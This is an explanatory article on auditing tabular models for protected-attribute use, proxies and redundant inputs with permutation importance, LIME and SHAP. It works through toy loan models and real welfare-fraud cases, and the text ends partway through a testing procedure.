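# Using feature attribution to audit tabular models for bias and redundant inputs

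## What the audit asks, and the example used throughout

Feature attribution methods explain a trained model by giving each input an attribution score, which measures how much that input contributed to the model's predictions. Auditors of models that make decisions about people use these scores to find out whether a model relies on a protected attribute such as sex or race, either directly or through another input that stands in for it. They also use the scores to find inputs that the model's owner could remove without changing the output. Both questions are studied with most of the same tools, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

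### Tabular models and their inputs

A tabular model makes predictions from a table in which each row is a person or a case and each column holds one fact about them. The model turns each row into a score, such as the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, that a candidate will suit a job, or that a welfare claim contains an error. From 2017, the city of Rotterdam used such a model to flag suspected cheats among its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained the system and found that it took 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills.

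Rotterdam's model used gradient-boosted decision trees, a very common design for tabular data. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about a row (is the person under 30? does she live in this district?) that ends in a number. Boosting trains many small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and combines their outputs. According to the web page *rotterdam risk scores*, the Rotterdam model used 500 such trees. Gradient boosting made up 32% of reported AI uses in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Transformers, the design behind chatbots, came second with 10%.

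*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested boosted trees and neural networks on 3,030 tables, and a pretrained "foundation model" on 1,815 of them, and found no dominant winner. Auditors therefore benefit from methods that work on any model. Most attribution methods need only black-box access, meaning that the auditor can change the inputs at will and observe the outputs.

A feature is a column that the model reads. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which law or policy restricts decisions. It may or may not be one of the features. A proxy is an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected attribute. In *On Explaining Unfairness*, Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024) give zip codes as a possible proxy for race, résumé keywords as one for gender, and personality tests as one for disability.

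Leaving the protected column out of the table does not rule out bias, because other columns can act as proxies for it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and dismiss it as ineffective, since a model can often predict the missing attribute from other features. When Amsterdam tried to build a welfare model, the developers knew of this danger. Lighthouse Reports found that none of the model's 15 features explicitly referred to gender, racial background or any other characteristic protected by discrimination law. The first version still flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants for investigation, compared with 34.58% of Dutch applicants.

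### Two small loan models

Real models are too large for anyone to know the right answer to an audit question in advance. A toy example avoids this. Suppose that a lender scores applicants from three yes/no columns, each of which is 1 for half of the applicants:

- G records which of two protected groups a person belongs to.
- P is a postcode flag that equals G for 90% of people.
- I marks a high income and is independent of both G and P.

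The score is an estimated chance of repayment, so a higher score is better for the applicant. The lender has two candidate models:

Model A: score = 0.2 + 0.4 × I + 0.2 × G

Model B: score = 0.2 + 0.4 × I + 0.2 × P

Model A uses the protected attribute, while Model B uses the postcode flag instead. Half the people in each row of the table below have a high income.

| G | P | Share of people | A, low income | A, high income | B, low income | B, high income |
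|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In Model A, the mean score is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.60 for people with G = 1 and 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40 for people with G = 0. The gap is 0.20, which equals the weight on G. Income doesn't contribute to the gap because both groups have the same share of high earners.

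In Model B, the gap comes from P, which is 1 90% of the time when G = 1 and 10% of the time when G = 0. The mean scores are 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 and 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, a gap of 0.16. Replacing the protected attribute G with the postcode flag P as an input removes only a fifth of the gap.

A local attribution score describes how much an input contributes to one prediction. For example, Model A gives 0.8 to an applicant with a high income and G = 1, while the average applicant gets 0.5. Her income accounts for 0.2 of the 0.3 difference (the weight of 0.4 times the distance between her value of 1 and the average of 0.5), and G accounts for 0.1. A global score describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. One common global score is the average of the local scores, ignoring their signs, which here is 0.2 for income and 0.1 for G. Other methods define a contribution differently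 and can give other numbers for the same model.

### Three measures of the gap between groups

The simplest group gap is a difference in mean scores, but applicants are affected by the lender's decisions, and the lender approves everyone who scores above some cut-off. D = 1 denotes an approval, and Y = 1 denotes a loan that the borrower repays, or would repay if approved. Three measures of the group gap dominate the literature.

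Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

Pr(D = 1 | G = 1) = Pr(D = 1 | G = 0)

Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = 1) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = 0)

Equalized odds requires the same, and equal approval rates among the people who would default as well:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = 1) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = 0), for y = 0 and for y = 1

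In each case the group gap is the left side minus the right, and equalized odds has two gaps, one for each value of y. Some auditors prefer a ratio, as in the "80% rule" in US employment practice, under which the selection rate of the protected group should be at least 80% of the rate for everyone else. Ratios become unstable when few people in either group get a favourable decision, which is a reason to work with differences.

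The gap in approval rates depends heavily on the cut-off. If the lender approves scores above 0.7, Model A approves 50% of the people with G = 1 and nobody with G = 0, a gap of 0.50. Model B approves 45% of those with G = 1 and 5% of those with G = 0, a gap of 0.40. If the lender lowers the cut-off to 0.5, both models approve everyone with a high income and nobody else. The approval rate is then 50% in both groups, so demographic parity holds exactly, although the gaps in mean score are still 0.20 for Model A and 0.16 for Model B.

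The other two measures need data on who repays. Suppose Model A's scores are exactly right, so that a person with a score of 0.8 repays with probability 0.8. With the cut-off at 0.5, the lender approves two thirds of the would-be repayers with G = 1 and three quarters of those with G = 0. Among would-be defaulters, it approves 25% of those with G = 1 and 33% of those with G = 0. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both fail by about 8 percentage points, and this time the group with the higher mean score is at a disadvantage. This happens because the lender decides on income alone, while in this imagined population many people with G = 1 and a low income also repay.

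Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on two grounds. It allows a lender to pick qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. Equalized odds always permits a perfect predictor. Equal opportunity is a weaker version of equalized odds that protects only the people who deserve the favourable decision. Both depend on Y, which can itself be doubtful. Amsterdam conceded that its labels for which claims warranted investigation were open to subjective interpretation, so any error rate computed from them has the same weakness.

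Amsterdam's figures also show that the measures can disagree about which group a real model treats worse. Here a flag is the unfavourable decision. Among applicants whose claims did not warrant investigation, the model flagged 43.88% of the non-Dutch and 25.86% of the Dutch. This is an 18-point gap in equal opportunity if not being flagged counts as the favourable outcome. Calculating the other half of equalized odds from the published rates shows that, among applicants whose claims did warrant investigation, the model flagged about 59% of the non-Dutch and 44% of the Dutch. But the false discovery rate, the share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly, was worse for the Dutch, at 39.60% compared with 33.33% for the non-Dutch.

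Tuning cannot remove this sort of conflict. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, review known results showing that demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration (a given score means the same chance of the outcome in every group) cannot all hold when the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. An auditor has to choose a measure before looking for the features behind the gap, because a feature can widen the gap on one measure and narrow it on another.

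### Five questions

All measures of a group gap describe a model's outputs. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious because they depend only on the decisions or scores, the outcomes and the groups, not on the individual features. They prove that no oblivious test can distinguish between certain situations that most people would judge differently. The loan models give a simple version of the problem. A third model that used G, the protected attribute, directly with a weight of 0.16 would have the same gap in mean score as Model B, which does not use G. A model can also pass a group test while using the protected attribute. With the cut-off at 0.5, Model A passes the demographic parity test even though it adds 0.2 to the score of everyone with G = 1.

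So an auditor also has to look at the features. Asking whether a lending model "uses" race can mean several things, and each has its own test.

| Question | Test that settles it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model use the protected attribute directly? | Change only G in a row and see whether the score moves. | Yes, by 0.20 | No |
| Does it use a proxy? | See whether a column predicts G and whether changing that column alone moves the score. | No | Yes, P |
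| Which features carry the group gap? | Shuffle one column across all rows and compute the gap again. | G | P |
| Which inputs are unused? | Set a column to one fixed value in every row and see whether any prediction moves. | P | G |
| Which inputs are replaceable? | Train again without the column and compare the error on fresh data. | None fully; P could replace most of G | None fully; G could replace most of P |

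The last line assumes that repayment really follows each model's scores and that the lender may train on all three columns.

Direct use and proxy use correspond roughly to a distinction in law. *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues, 2025) describes direct discrimination, or disparate treatment, as unfair treatment based on membership of a protected class. In indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, the decision harms members of the class even though nobody used their membership explicitly. Sorelle Friedler's slides on auditing (2023) make a similar distinction between tests. An audit for direct influence replaces a feature with random noise and measures how much worse the model does, while an audit for indirect influence also removes the traces of that feature in the other columns. Replacing G with noise in Model B would change nothing, so an auditor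 who ran only the direct audit would clear the model.

A column is a proxy if it predicts the protected attribute and the model's score depends on it. Checking only one of these conditions can flag the wrong column. In Model A, column P predicts G for 90% of people, but the score does not depend on P. A search for correlations with G would therefore flag a column that has no effect. Changing income moves the score by 0.4, more than changing any other column, but income carries no information about G, so a check of effects alone would wrongly flag it. Real proxies can be harder to find than P because several columns may each predict the protected attribute poorly but together predict it well.

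Finding a proxy also doesn't settle whether its use is objectionable. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick imagine a moving company whose hiring model receives both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. The two correlate with each other and with the hiring decisions. An analyst sees that the model approves 20% of the women. She replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random value, and the number of approvals stays the same. When she does this to lifting ability, women's hiring rises by 20%. The model therefore relies on lifting ability, which the company could defend in the US as a business necessity. It could not use that defence if the model relied on gender. The experiment shows which input the model relies on, but a person still has to judge whether the job requires heavy lifting.

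A ranked list of important features is least useful for the question about the group gap. Income is the top feature in both loan models, with twice the weight of any other, yet it contributes nothing to the gap in mean score. Shuffling the income column leaves the gap at 0.20 in Model A and 0.16 in Model B. Shuffling G in Model A, while still comparing people by their true group, removes the gap. The same question arises in disputes over admissions tests. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) uses the example of whether US colleges should consider GRE and TOEFL scores, which may cause a disparity between groups. Deciding this requires knowing how much of the disparity passes through the scores, then weighing that against how much the scores matter for admissions.

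Experiments on real data support the distinction between direct use and the group gap. Datta and colleagues trained four types of model on Adult, a table of US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained each type once with gender as an input and once without. Removing the column necessarily reduced the influence of gender to zero, but the correlation between gender and the model's output hardly changed. With logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs, it went from 0.218 to 0.215, and it changed by no more than 0.003 in any of the four types. In a model that did receive gender, marital status had the most influence on the gap between men and women.

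The second job is removing redundant columns, and "redundant" also has two meanings: unused and replaceable. The owner can delete an unused input without changing the model, because the output never depended on it. A replaceable input does affect the output, so the owner who deletes it has to train a new model that uses other columns in its place. If the deleted column is a protected attribute and the columns that replace it are its proxies, the new model will be very similar to Model B.

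### Where the practice came from

The basic experiment, changing an input and recording what happens to the output, is older than most of today's tools. Friedler cites a 2014 paper by Andreas Henelius and colleagues on exploring classifiers by randomising their inputs. In 2015 Datta, Datta and colleagues, in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, set out conditions that any fair measure of a feature's influence should meet and derived the one measure that meets them. The moving company example comes from the 2016 work on quantitative input influence, which made the idea useful for audits. It let the analyst measure influence on one person's decision, a group's approval rate or the gap between two groups. It also used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players who earned them jointly, to divide influence among inputs that act together.

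Two general-purpose methods then spread these ideas beyond fairness research. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, makes many altered copies of a row, runs them through the model and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, applies the Shapley value to a single prediction, with the features as the players. By 2024, explaining models was common practice in finance. In the Bank of England survey, 81% of the firms that used AI had some method of explaining their models. The two most popular were feature importance (72%), which ranks features across the whole model, and SHAP (64%).

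## Choosing a score and deciding what it means to remove a feature

An auditor measures a feature's contribution by comparing the model's behaviour with and without it. Most trained models need a value in every column, so she cannot leave one blank. Permutation importance gives each applicant another applicant's value for the feature. The drop-and-retrain score trains a second model without the column. LIME and SHAP fill the column with many substitute values and record how the predictions change. The choice of method affects the result. On Model B, the loan model that uses the postcode flag P and ignores the protected attribute G, one version of SHAP assigns G a contribution and another assigns it none.

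### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The auditor runs the model on rows with known outcomes (labels) and records the average error. She then shuffles the values in one column, runs the model again and subtracts the old error from the new one. Repeating the shuffle and averaging the results reduces the effect of chance. The method needs labels and black-box access, but no retraining.

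Suppose Model B's scores are exactly right. The error is the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default). Even a perfect model has some error because nobody can know for certain who will repay. This error averages s × (1 − s) for applicants with score s, and 0.20 over Model B's four equally common scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Shuffling P changes its value for half of the applicants, which moves each of their scores by 0.2 and adds 0.2² = 0.04 to their expected squared error. Over all applicants, the error rises by 0.02, to 0.22. The same calculation gives a rise of 0.08 for income and 0 for G.

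Because permutation importance measures error, it can miss a feature that changes the model's scores without making them more accurate. If repayment really depended on income alone, with a probability of 0.3 for low earners and 0.7 for high earners, Model B's scores would be 0.1 too high for everyone with P = 1 and 0.1 too low for everyone else. Shuffling P would change whose scores were too high or too low, but every score would still be off by 0.1. P would therefore have an importance of zero, even though it moves scores by 0.2. This is a serious weakness in a bias audit, which aims to find arbitrary penalties like this one.

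### Dropping a column and retraining

The drop-and-retrain score, also known as LOCO (leave one covariate out), is the rise in error when the owner trains the model again without the column. Without P, the best model that can be trained on income and G is:

score = 0.22 + 0.4 × I + 0.16 × G

This score is off by 0.02 for the 90% of people whose postcode flag matches their group and by 0.18 for the other 10%. The error therefore rises by 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.0036, less than a fifth of the 0.02 increase from shuffling. The new model also uses the protected attribute directly, which Model B did not.

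Shuffling P raises the error more than retraining without it, partly because shuffling inserts wrong values, while a retrained model can settle on an average. If the lender had no G column either, the retrained model would have to treat everyone with the same income alike. Every score would be off by 0.1, and the error would rise by 0.01, half as much as with shuffling. With G in the table, the error rises by only 0.0036, because G predicts P for most people.

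Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove the general rule for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. Shuffling a column raises the squared error by twice the squared weight times the column's variance. Dropping it raises the error by the squared weight times only the variance that the other columns cannot predict. P has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 remains once G is known:

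Shuffling P: 2 × 0.2² × 0.25 = 0.02

Dropping P: 0.2² × 0.09 = 0.0036

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) distinguishes a fitted model's reliance on a variable from the variable's predictive value in the population. The 0.02 measures how heavily the fitted Model B relies on P. The 0.0036 measures how much accuracy the lender would lose by doing without P, and it would be the same for any other model that predicted equally well from the same data.

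Dropping one column at a time can therefore hide a heavily used proxy. If the table held a second copy of P, dropping either copy would not hurt performance because the model could use the other. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling correlated columns together and then retraining.

The drop-and-retrain score needs labels, the training data and the owner's training procedure, so an outside auditor can rarely compute it. It also requires training a new model for every column. Tabular foundation models make this step easier because they predict from labelled example rows without further training, so "retraining" means deleting the column from those rows. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran simulations in which they knew each variable's true importance. On average, drop-and-retrain scores from these models were closer to the truth than scores from boosted trees, in both ranking and size.

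### LIME

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse the standard version of LIME for tables. It explains one prediction in five steps:

1. Divide the range of each numerical feature into bins, four by default, with about the same number of training rows in each.
2. Make an altered copy of the row by picking a bin at random for each feature and drawing a value from within it. Repeat this many times.
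3. For each copy, mark each feature 1 if it stayed in its original bin and 0 if it moved.
4. Run the model on every copy. Give each copy the weight exp(−k / 2ν²), where k is the number of features that moved and ν is a setting called the bandwidth. Copies close to the original count for more.
5. Fit a weighted linear model that predicts the score from the 1s and 0s. Its coefficients are the attribution scores.

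Each column in the loan table has only two values, so the marks record whether a copy kept the applicant's value. For an applicant with a high income and P = 1, the linear model can reproduce Model B exactly. Without a penalty that shrinks the coefficients, it gives 0.4 to income, 0.2 to P and 0 to G. SHAP gives P half as much as LIME because it compares P = 1 with the average of 0.5, while LIME compares it with P = 0.

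LIME needs no labels or retraining, only access to the model and summary statistics of the training data, such as the bin boundaries. It can show that the model uses the protected column directly, since Garreau and von Luxburg prove that unused features get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. But a zero weight doesn't prove that the column is unused, because some bandwidths cancel the coefficient of a feature that the model does use. Garreau and von Luxburg also found misleading artifacts when LIME explained decision trees, which counts against it for tabular audits, where boosted trees are common.

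### SHAP

SHAP starts from the average score and reveals the applicant's features one at a time, recording how far each one moves the expected score. The size of each move can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The SHAP value of feature j is:

φ(j) = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], summed over every set S of features that leaves out j

w(S) = |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

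d is the number of features and S is a set of features already revealed. The value function v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The weight w(S) is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature j. With three features, this weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set holding one of the other two features, and 1/3 for the set holding both.

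An applicant's SHAP values always add up to the difference between her score and the average score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that only one additive method has this property along with two others. The more important of those two, consistency, means that a feature's attribution cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs. LIME's usual settings can violate additivity, consistency, or both.

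The proof takes the value function as given, and auditors can define it in two ways. Marginal SHAP fills in the hidden features with values drawn from the whole dataset, while conditional SHAP uses values typical of people who share the known features. The table shows both for an applicant with G = 1, P = 1 and a high income, whom Model B scores at 0.8.

| Features revealed | Expected score, marginal | Expected score, conditional |
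|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| G | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| P | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| I | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| G and P | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| G and I | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| P and I | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The columns differ only where G is known and P is hidden. Marginal SHAP still fills in P = 1 half of the time, so learning G doesn't change the expected score. Conditional SHAP uses the fact that 90% of people with G = 1 also have P = 1, so learning that G = 1 raises the expected score by 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.08.

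In the marginal column, G never changes the score, so it gets 0. P always adds 0.10 and income always adds 0.20. In the conditional column, G adds 0.08 if it comes before P and nothing if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so G gets 0.04. P adds 0.10 if it comes before G but only 0.02 if it comes after, for an average of 0.06. Income is independent of both, so it still gets 0.20. The values add up to 0.30 in both columns, which is the applicant's score of 0.8 minus the average of 0.5.

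For someone with G = 1 and P = 0, the marginal value of P is −0.10. In the conditional version, G still gets 0.04. P subtracts 0.10 if it comes before G and 0.18 if it comes after, because G = 1 has already raised the model's expected output by 0.08. The average for P is therefore −0.14. The results for people with G = 0 are the same with the signs reversed.

Averaging the absolute values over everyone gives P a global conditional score of 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.068. In Model A, G and P swap places.

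| Mean absolute SHAP | G | P | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, marginal | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Model B, marginal | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Model A, conditional | 0.068 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Model B, conditional | 0.04 | 0.068 | 0.20 |

Marginal SHAP separates the model that uses the protected attribute from the one that doesn't, but conditional SHAP gives G a positive score in both models. The more strongly G and P are correlated, the harder it is to tell from the conditional scores which one a model uses. If P always equalled G, both features would get a conditional score of 0.05 in both models.

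### Computing SHAP values

The formula covers every subset of the features. Three features have 8 subsets, but the 315 inputs of Rotterdam's welfare model have 2^315, a number with 95 digits. Practical methods either sample the subsets or use the model's structure.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, is a sampling method that works on any model. It picks subsets at random, estimates v(S) for each by filling the hidden features from background data (a set of rows that the auditor supplies), and fits a weighted linear regression much like LIME's. The difference lies in the weights. A subset of size s out of d features gets the weight:

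(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size

When the regression uses these weights and the total of its coefficients is fixed so that additivity holds, the coefficients are the SHAP values. The weights are largest for subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the features. With 15 features, a subset of one feature has a weight of 1/15, compared with 1/25,740 for a subset of seven.

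KernelSHAP's results vary with the subsets sampled. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compared sampling methods on boosted-tree models. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs each subset with its complement converged fastest on tables with 10 and 79 features, but on a table with 280 features, methods that spent more samples on the features with the most variable contributions did better.

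TreeSHAP works only on tree models and needs access to the trees, but it doesn't randomly sample subsets. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents the algorithm, which tracks what proportion of all subsets would reach each leaf of a tree. Its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the maximum number of leaves in a tree and D the depth. That makes SHAP practical for a model with hundreds of trees.

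TreeSHAP has two versions, and an auditor should record which one she ran. Interventional TreeSHAP computes marginal SHAP exactly for the chosen background rows. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is meant to approximate conditional SHAP. At a split on a hidden feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. The approximation can be poor. For example, a set of trees can reproduce Model B without splitting on G. Revealing G then changes nothing, so path-dependent TreeSHAP gives G a score of 0, while true conditional SHAP gives it 0.04. An auditor who chose this version to detect indirect reliance on G would miss that reliance.

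### Describing the model or describing the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function. Because this function is hard to compute, they suggested assuming that the features are independent, which turns it into the marginal value function. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two functions agree only when the features are independent. Researchers have argued about whether the marginal version is a crude approximation or the better definition.

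Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal SHAP by distinguishing a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the computer. If someone types a different value into the G cell, the P cell stays as it was, however correlated the two are in the population. An auditor who wants to know how an input affects the output should therefore leave the other inputs at their usual distribution. In their simplest example, two inputs are always equal, and the model returns the first and ignores the second. Conditional SHAP splits the credit evenly between them, while marginal SHAP gives the second none. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, also argues on causal grounds that the conditional approach is unsound.

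The documentation for *shapr* (2025), a conditional SHAP package, makes the opposite case. Marginal SHAP runs the model on implausible combinations of feature values that never appeared in training, where the model's output has little practical meaning. The resulting SHAP values can mislead when features are strongly dependent.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose, and they give an example for each. The first is a model that predicts default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. It had to, because in a linear model marginal SHAP is the weight times the feature's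 distance from its average, which is exactly the change the test produces. The result therefore isn't independent evidence that marginal SHAP is better.

In their other example, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to use only a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP identified more of the 40 because it also assigned importance to correlated genes that the model did not use. This is useful to a biologist, who cares more about which genes affect the response than about which ones the model used.

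A bias audit is usually closer to the loan example, since the auditor has to say what a particular model does. But conditional SHAP can score a column the model never received, which is useful in some audits. In a study of 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional SHAP also gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input but correlates with the inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that auditors could detect hidden bias by scoring race or sex in the same way for a model that excludes them. They add that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find stand-ins for a protected attribute.

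On the loan models, conditional SHAP is useful only as a first screen. Its score of 0.04 for G in Model B correctly indicates that the model's outputs carry information about the protected group, but it doesn't identify P as the source. Direct use of G would produce the same warning, as in Model A, where G scores 0.068. Marginal SHAP correctly gives G a score of zero in Model B, but that doesn't rule out proxy use. An auditor can report both, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does for four prediction tasks on US census data.

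Conditional SHAP is also much harder to compute. In the loan table, an auditor can average over everyone with G = 1, who make up half the rows. But few people in a dataset will share an exact height such as 5.879 feet, an example from Chen and colleagues' 2022 survey. Matching on similar heights helps, but it requires a definition of "similar" and fails when many features are known. Other methods assume that the data follow a normal distribution, or train an extra model to predict the score from any subset of features. The estimates are generally biased, and outside artificial examples the true values aren't available to check them against. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses TabPFN, a model pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, which can make these predictions without separate training for each subset.

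### Impossible rows

The objection about implausible combinations applies to every method that changes one column while ignoring its correlation with the rest, including permutation importance, LIME and marginal SHAP. Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling a pregnancy column in a table that also records sex produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women. In the loan data, P differs from G for 10% of people. After shuffling, they differ for 50%, so any odd behaviour by the model on such people counts five times as much in the attribution score as in the lender's real business. Model B has no odd behaviour, because P is worth 0.2 for every applicant. But a model trained on real data may never have learned how to handle such rows.

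Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the problem with a random forest. They generated an outcome that depended on only one feature, then added an irrelevant feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Where there were data, the forest's predictions followed the first feature. In the empty regions where one feature was high and the other low, each tree based its prediction on data from one end or the other, so the forest's output also varied with the irrelevant feature. Shuffling that feature moved many rows into those regions and made it look important. The score correctly described the forest's behavior there, but such cases hardly ever occur.

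The distortion can be very large. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) tests three models on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 entries and 13 features. The most accurate on held-out data was a linear regression with added terms for pairs of features. Shuffling the feature ZN raised the model's squared error by about 220, more than twice the variance of the house values (about 84). Restricting the shuffle to realistic values reduced the increase to 0.72, and ZN was no longer the top feature.

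SHAP values were also distorted. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, the SHAP value of the tax rate was 448, because the calculation included predictions as low as −1,000 for altered versions of the house. Prices in this dataset are in thousands of dollars, so the lowest predictions were about negative one million dollars. The neural network and the random forest were affected much less. Comparing a model's predictions on the original and altered rows reveals the problem, because the altered rows produce a long tail of absurd predictions. Accuracy on held-out data does not, since the worst-affected model had the highest accuracy.

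One remedy is to shuffle only among similar people. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each column to a bell-shaped scale, predict it from the other columns, shuffle only the part the prediction misses, and convert the result back. This keeps the new rows close to the real ones, but it changes what the score measures. In their simulation, a feature's true restricted importance fell from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with another feature rose from 0 to 0.9, although its weight stayed the same.

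For Model B, shuffling P only among people with the same G and income changes 18% of the values and raises the error by 0.0072 instead of 0.02. If P always equalled G, the restricted shuffle would change nothing and P would score zero, even though the model's scores depended on it entirely. The restricted shuffle would reveal less about proxies that match the protected attribute more closely. An auditor looking for proxies should keep the unrestricted score, check that the predictions on altered rows are sensible, and use the restricted score as a second measurement.

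### Choosing the background data

Marginal SHAP compares each applicant with the background rows it uses to fill in hidden features, so changing those rows changes the comparison. The simplest choice is a single baseline row, but what that row represents can depend on arbitrary coding choices. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with a column for gender and a baseline of all zeros. If 0 stands for male, being male has a SHAP value of zero. Recoding the column so that 1 stands for male changes the value to −10, although the model's predictions stay the same. A baseline of averages avoids this problem in linear models, but in other models it means scoring a person who is half male and half female.

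Using many real rows as the background is usually better, but the attribution depends on which rows are used. Suppose an applicant to Model B has P = 1. Against everyone in the data, whose average P is 0.5, the postcode flag's attribution is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10. It is 0.02 against only people with G = 1, whose average P is 0.9, and 0.18 against only people with G = 0. All three values are correct, but each compares the applicant with a different group. An auditor who used only people with G = 1 as the background would make the flag look harmless for most of that group. The global score would not reveal this, since the mean absolute attribution of P over all applicants is 0.10 with each background.

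For questions about the model as a whole, the background should be a random sample of the people it scores. To explain why a lender refused someone, the auditor might compare her with approved applicants instead. If the sample has to be small, Chen and colleagues suggest grouping similar rows and picking from each group, so the background still covers the range of the data.

Standard benchmarks do not settle these choices. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of SHAP, with different baselines and background distributions, on five datasets that included credit and fraud data. No version did best on all metrics. The study also tested the explanations on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. None of the versions made reviewers more accurate, but explanations did make them more confident. How clear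 or convincing an explanation looks is therefore a poor reason to choose a method.

### Matching the score to the question

Permutation importance is a quick way to find the columns that a model's accuracy depends on. It does not settle any of the five audit questions by itself, because the score depends on both how the model uses a column and how well that use matches the labels.

Marginal SHAP helps with four of the five questions and needs neither labels nor retraining. If a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout the data, that is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the feature, but not proof. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example of a model that depends on such a feature.

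| Audit question | Suitable score | What the auditor needs | Result for Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model use the protected attribute directly? | Marginal SHAP of the protected column, or its LIME coefficient | Ability to run the model; background rows for SHAP or summary statistics for LIME | No: G scores 0 |
| Does it use a proxy? | Marginal SHAP of each other column, plus a check of whether the column predicts the protected attribute | Ability to run the model; rows that record the protected attribute | Yes: P scores 0.10 and matches G for 90% of people |
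| Which features carry the group gap? | Marginal SHAP with its signs kept, compared between the groups | Ability to run the model; rows that record the protected attribute | P |
| Which inputs are unused? | Marginal SHAP, confirmed by fixing the column at one value | Ability to run the model; background rows | G |
| Which inputs are replaceable? | Drop-and-retrain score | Labels, training data and the training procedure | P, mostly: dropping it raises the error from 0.20 to 0.2036 |

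## Testing whether the model uses a protected attribute directly

An auditor who can run the model can test for direct use by changing the protected attribute in a row of data and checking whether the model's output changes. Attribution scores are a less reliable test, but they show how the attribute's influence compares with that of other inputs, and model owners often compute them anyway. It is worth using both methods and investigating any disagreement between them.

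### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of rows from each group, including both approvals and refusals.
2. Compute a local score for the protected column in every row, using marginal SHAP or LIME.
3. In each group, average the n scores φ twice, once with their signs and once without:

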